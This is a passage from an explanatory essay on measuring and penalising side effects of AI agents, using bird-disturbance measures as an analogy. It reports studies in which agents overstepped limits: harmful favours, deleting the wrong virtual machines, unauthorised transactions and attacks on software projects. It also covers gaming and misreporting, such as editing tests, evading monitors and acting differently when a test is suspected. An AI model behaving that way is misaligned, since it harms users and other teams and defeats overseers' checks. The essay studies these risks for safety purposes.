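| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible response | Other programs fail their tests or colleagues complain, sometimes much later | Some people mute the assistant, but others put up with it |
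| Reading outside the agent's control | Yes, if the tests run where the agent can't change them | Only partly, because the assistant chooses when and how to ask |
| Response tied to harm | Somebody can undo the edit and run the tests again | Somebody would have to compare people's work with and without interruptions |
| Countable exposure | Yes, from the history of edits | Yes, from the record of messages |

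### Favours that break other people's programs

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two AI agents separate programming tasks in one collection of files. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped answering. One agent still needed a change to a file that the other owned. The owner could make that change without review, and the researchers call doing so a favour. Three more programs belonging to absent teams could depend on the same files.

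In "trap" tasks, the obvious change broke an absent team's program, but a more careful change avoided this. For example, one program needed to handle 1,000 items per page when the shared limit was 100. Adding a separate limit for that program avoided the harm caused by raising the shared limit for everyone.

The absent teams couldn't object, and the tests that the agents could run kept passing after a harmful change, so the researchers used hidden tests in place of the teams' response. They counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and undoing only that favour made them pass again. The baseline was the same set of files without the favour. Nobody can rerun a winter on a tidal flat with one of the robot's crossings removed, so the method may suit software better than birds. A failed test is still only a sign of harm, because the teams were fictional and nobody lost time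 or money.

Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of 400 runs, and 43.7% of the favours in trap tasks caused harm. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Choudhury and her co-authors then tried to make the favours safer. The table shows their results for GPT-6 Luna in 200 trap tasks per condition, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

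| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Report of what failed | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Report that also names the exact edit | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. With it, the agents did favours in 70.5% of tasks, compared with 77.5% without it. But the number of harmless favours rose by 20, so the agents often found a safer way to help instead of refusing. The penalty did prevent some good work. In one task, an owner without the penalty let a single program keep its logs for longer, which harmed nobody. With the penalty, the owner approved of the same change but didn't make it.

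This "penalty" was a rule in the agents' instructions, and the researchers didn't train the models on it. An agent gained 10 points for each of its own tests that passed, and both agents lost 10 for each absent team's test that failed. Both agents also saw a record of earlier losses, so the result combines the effects of the penalty and the information. The reports had a similar effect without any points, and the agents helped more often. Telling an agent what it broke may matter at least as much as penalizing it for the damage.

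Two simpler remedies eliminated favours. The first was to tell agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed, but then the agents that depended on the owners couldn't finish. The second was to keep the reviewer available, and the share of tasks in which the dependent agent succeeded rose from 54% to 93%. That comparison used only ten runs per condition, but a reliable reviewer might be better than any penalty.

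### Penalising actions that a program can check

A designer can also penalise an action without waiting for anyone's response. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with a reward for finishing the task and a separate penalty for forbidden actions. A simple program checked each action against fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting a database. Agents also earned a small credit for required steps, such as checking a customer's identity before acting.

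The method works partly because this kind of training has the model try the same task several times and learn from how each attempt's score compares with the average. If four attempts all fail and score 0, the model learns nothing. But if one of them also wipes a folder and loses 1 point, the average drops to −0.25, which puts that attempt 0.75 below average and the others 0.25 above it. The model can then learn not to wipe folders even though it can't yet do the task.

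Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into isolated computer systems. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, five times with the penalty and five times without it. The number of destructive actions per attempt fell from 3.71 to 0.66. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agents weren't just doing less.

However, the agents finished only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiment can't show whether a more capable model would give up destructive shortcuts that helped it finish. Li and Shi expect the benefit to last at higher success rates but haven't tested this on a highly capable model.

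They recommend checking four things before using a penalty:

1. It targets a specific action that a program can check, not a lack of progress.
2. The reward for finishing the task remains the agent's main reason to act.
3. The agent earns credit for the acceptable alternative.
4. The agent can find that alternative early in training and can't easily fake it.

A penalty on its own fails the second check. When Li and Shi removed the task reward, success fell to zero in every run because doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid the penalty, a problem they call the *inaction trap*.

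In the terms used for the tidal flat, this is a penalty on exposure, like penalizing an agent for passing within 100 metres of a flock. It doesn't require a visible response, and the agent has little control over the reading. But Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, so somebody had to know in advance which actions were harmful. The rules also don't show how much worse deleting a customer database is than deleting a temporary folder.

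### The baselines in developers' tests

In 2026 OpenAI published several tests of whether its agents damage things or do more than people ask. None of these tests produces a penalty, but each needs a baseline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which an agent had to undo its own changes after a long session without losing a simulated user's work. Restoring the starting state would have deleted that work, so the correct result was what the files would contain if the user had worked and the agent hadn't. This is in effect an inaction baseline, although OpenAI doesn't use the term. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for undoing its changes perfectly and 0.57 for preserving the user's work, compared with 0.18 and 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In simulations of internal coding work, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to treat existing work as its own, or to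 act when the user had only asked a question.

A related test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a user's changes to the files an agent was working on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for preserving them, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. The combined score is more useful, because an agent could avoid overwriting anything by doing no work.

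OpenAI also grades misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, so the baseline is a person's expectations rather than a state of the files. In one case, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It stopped when the user objected, but some unsaved work may already have been lost. A penalty that relied on the user's objection would have come too late to prevent any such loss.

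OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces where instructions were ambiguous and files were easy to mix up. Every task could be completed safely, so any damage was a change that the task didn't require. Counting only this damage fits the definition of a side effect better than comparing the outcome with a do-nothing baseline, which would also count the changes the user asked for. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, with and without a policy that told it when to stop and ask for approval.

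| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, using another AI system to flag misbehaviour. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra received 34. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to suspecting a test. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Anthropic also reports that reckless and destructive actions became substantially less common from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

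### An assistant that interrupts people

Asking for approval prevents some accidents but takes people's time. OpenAI has a test for unnecessary requests, which it defines as requests for permission when the agent already has what it needs to act and no policy or ambiguity requires it to wait.

The workplace results give a rough idea of when asking is worthwhile. If the approval policy made an agent interrupt its user once per task, 100 interruptions would prevent 10.8 unintended outcomes for Sol, or about one for every nine interruptions. For Astra, they would prevent 0.4, or one for every 250. The rate of one interruption per task is invented. The benefit in ordinary work is also probably smaller, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. Still, whether the same question is worth asking could depend on the model.

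The designer would still need to know how much harm an interruption does. Unlike birds, people can say that something bothers them, but their silence is hard to interpret. An employee who never mutes the assistant may find it helpful, or may be afraid of missing something from a manager. If the assistant learned to send its questions to whoever complained least, it would repeat the mistake of the robot that made fewer birds fly away by choosing the hungry flock.

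An employer could measure the harm from interruptions more directly. On half of the working days, chosen at random, the assistant would hold its non-urgent questions until the afternoon. The employer could then compare how much work people finished, how many errors they made and how tired they felt on the two sets of days. If people muted the assistant most often on the days when it harmed them most, muting would be a reasonable measure of harm. If not, the penalty should be based on the measured harm instead of muting.

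### Agents that learn to change the reading

A trained agent gets a smaller penalty if the birds stay put, while a walker who measures flight distances gains nothing. Training will favour any behaviour that lowers the penalty, whether or not the agent intends to cheat. A measure that ecologists have checked carefully with walkers could therefore stop tracking disturbance reliably once an agent trains on it.

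An agent could wear down the response, as the robot did with the birds, or it could interfere with the measurement. A coding agent could edit the tests that would have failed. An assistant could make "ask me later" easier to click than "stop asking", so that people mute it less often even though it interrupts them no less often. These examples are inferences, but Li and Shi consider a similar risk. They advise against using an AI model to judge whether an agent has followed the rules, because the agent may learn to fool that model.

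A capable agent may also be able to hide from a monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when researchers told it to. These results don't show that Astra does this without being told, but they are a reason to keep the tests and records on a system the agent can't change, and to compare them occasionally with a measure the penalty doesn't use, such as the hours people spend on repairs.

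### Harms with no record

Ecologists can plot a response curve because people have walked towards birds thousands of times. The worst things an AI agent could do may never have happened, in which case there are no responses to measure. Developers sometimes write a test only after something has gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, based a test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. OpenAI reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

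A long record without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. The monitor gave neither model a flag at level 4, the highest, in the 54,218 replayed tasks. Even if those tasks were typical and the monitor missed nothing, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, an agent would cause about 55 such events in a million tasks.

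Penalties based on measured harm shouldn't be the only protection against catastrophe. A general measure such as relative reachability could, in principle, penalise a new kind of harm, because it counts the loss of any kind of option. Where an agent could do something irreversible on a large scale, a hard limit makes more sense than a penalty, as it does near a rare bird's nest.

### Whose response counts

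Turner once argued that a measure of impact should be free of value judgements, because it matters most if we fail to teach an AI system what people value. If the measure depends on the same knowledge, it could fail along with the attempt to teach those values. If a designer could build a penalty that fully captured human values, the agent could pursue those values directly and wouldn't need a penalty. Turner no longer endorses the list of requirements that included this one, but the worry about a shared failure remains reasonable.

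A penalty based on measured responses can't meet that requirement. Somebody has to decide to count the birds on the flat but not the worms they eat. Choudhury and her co-authors made a similar choice when they penalized agents for breaking an absent team's program but not for leaving a colleague's request unanswered. They also set the penalty at 10 points for each failure, which gave a broken test the same weight as a passed one.

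The shared failure is less likely here, though, because the agent doesn't have to work out what people value. People choose the affected parties and measure the responses, and others can see and dispute those choices. However, anyone they leave out has no protection. A general measure also depends on choices about which states or goals to include, as we saw with the vase, but outsiders have more trouble recognising them. Krakovna also doubts that a value-neutral measure would be useful, which suggests that the requirement is too strict for a penalty on everyday side effects.

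### Why measured costs could still help

In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 19.46% of Sol's cases and 13.62% of Astra's at level 1 or 2, or about 10,600 and 7,400 cases. Many of these involved deception or overconfidence, but the rest would probably include enough everyday side effects to estimate how often each kind happens.

People can also check and correct these measurements. OpenAI labelled 21 real sessions as level 3 and ran its monitor on each one ten times. The monitor gave a high enough rating 97.6% of the time, and 69% of the time for 63 borderline sessions. These figures compare the monitor with OpenAI's own judgement. By definition, a level 3 rating predicts that the affected users would object, so a better check would ask them whether they did.

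A company could combine measured costs with the checkable rules that Li and Shi recommend. Suppose its records show that changing a shared default breaks another team's program 40% of the time, while adding a separate setting does so 2% of the time. If each repair takes three hours, the expected repair time is 1.2 hours for changing the default and 0.06 hours for adding the setting. The company would penalize the agent by that amount as soon as it made the edit, without waiting for a complaint. If the separate setting takes the agent half an hour longer to write, it is worthwhile if an hour of the agent's time costs less than about 2.3 hours of the other team's.

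Nobody has tested this combination. The company would also have to keep updating the figures, because an agent trained on these penalties might start making edits that break things but that the rules classify as harmless. To detect this, the company could undo a random sample of the "harmless" edits in a copy of the system and see whether any failed tests then passed.
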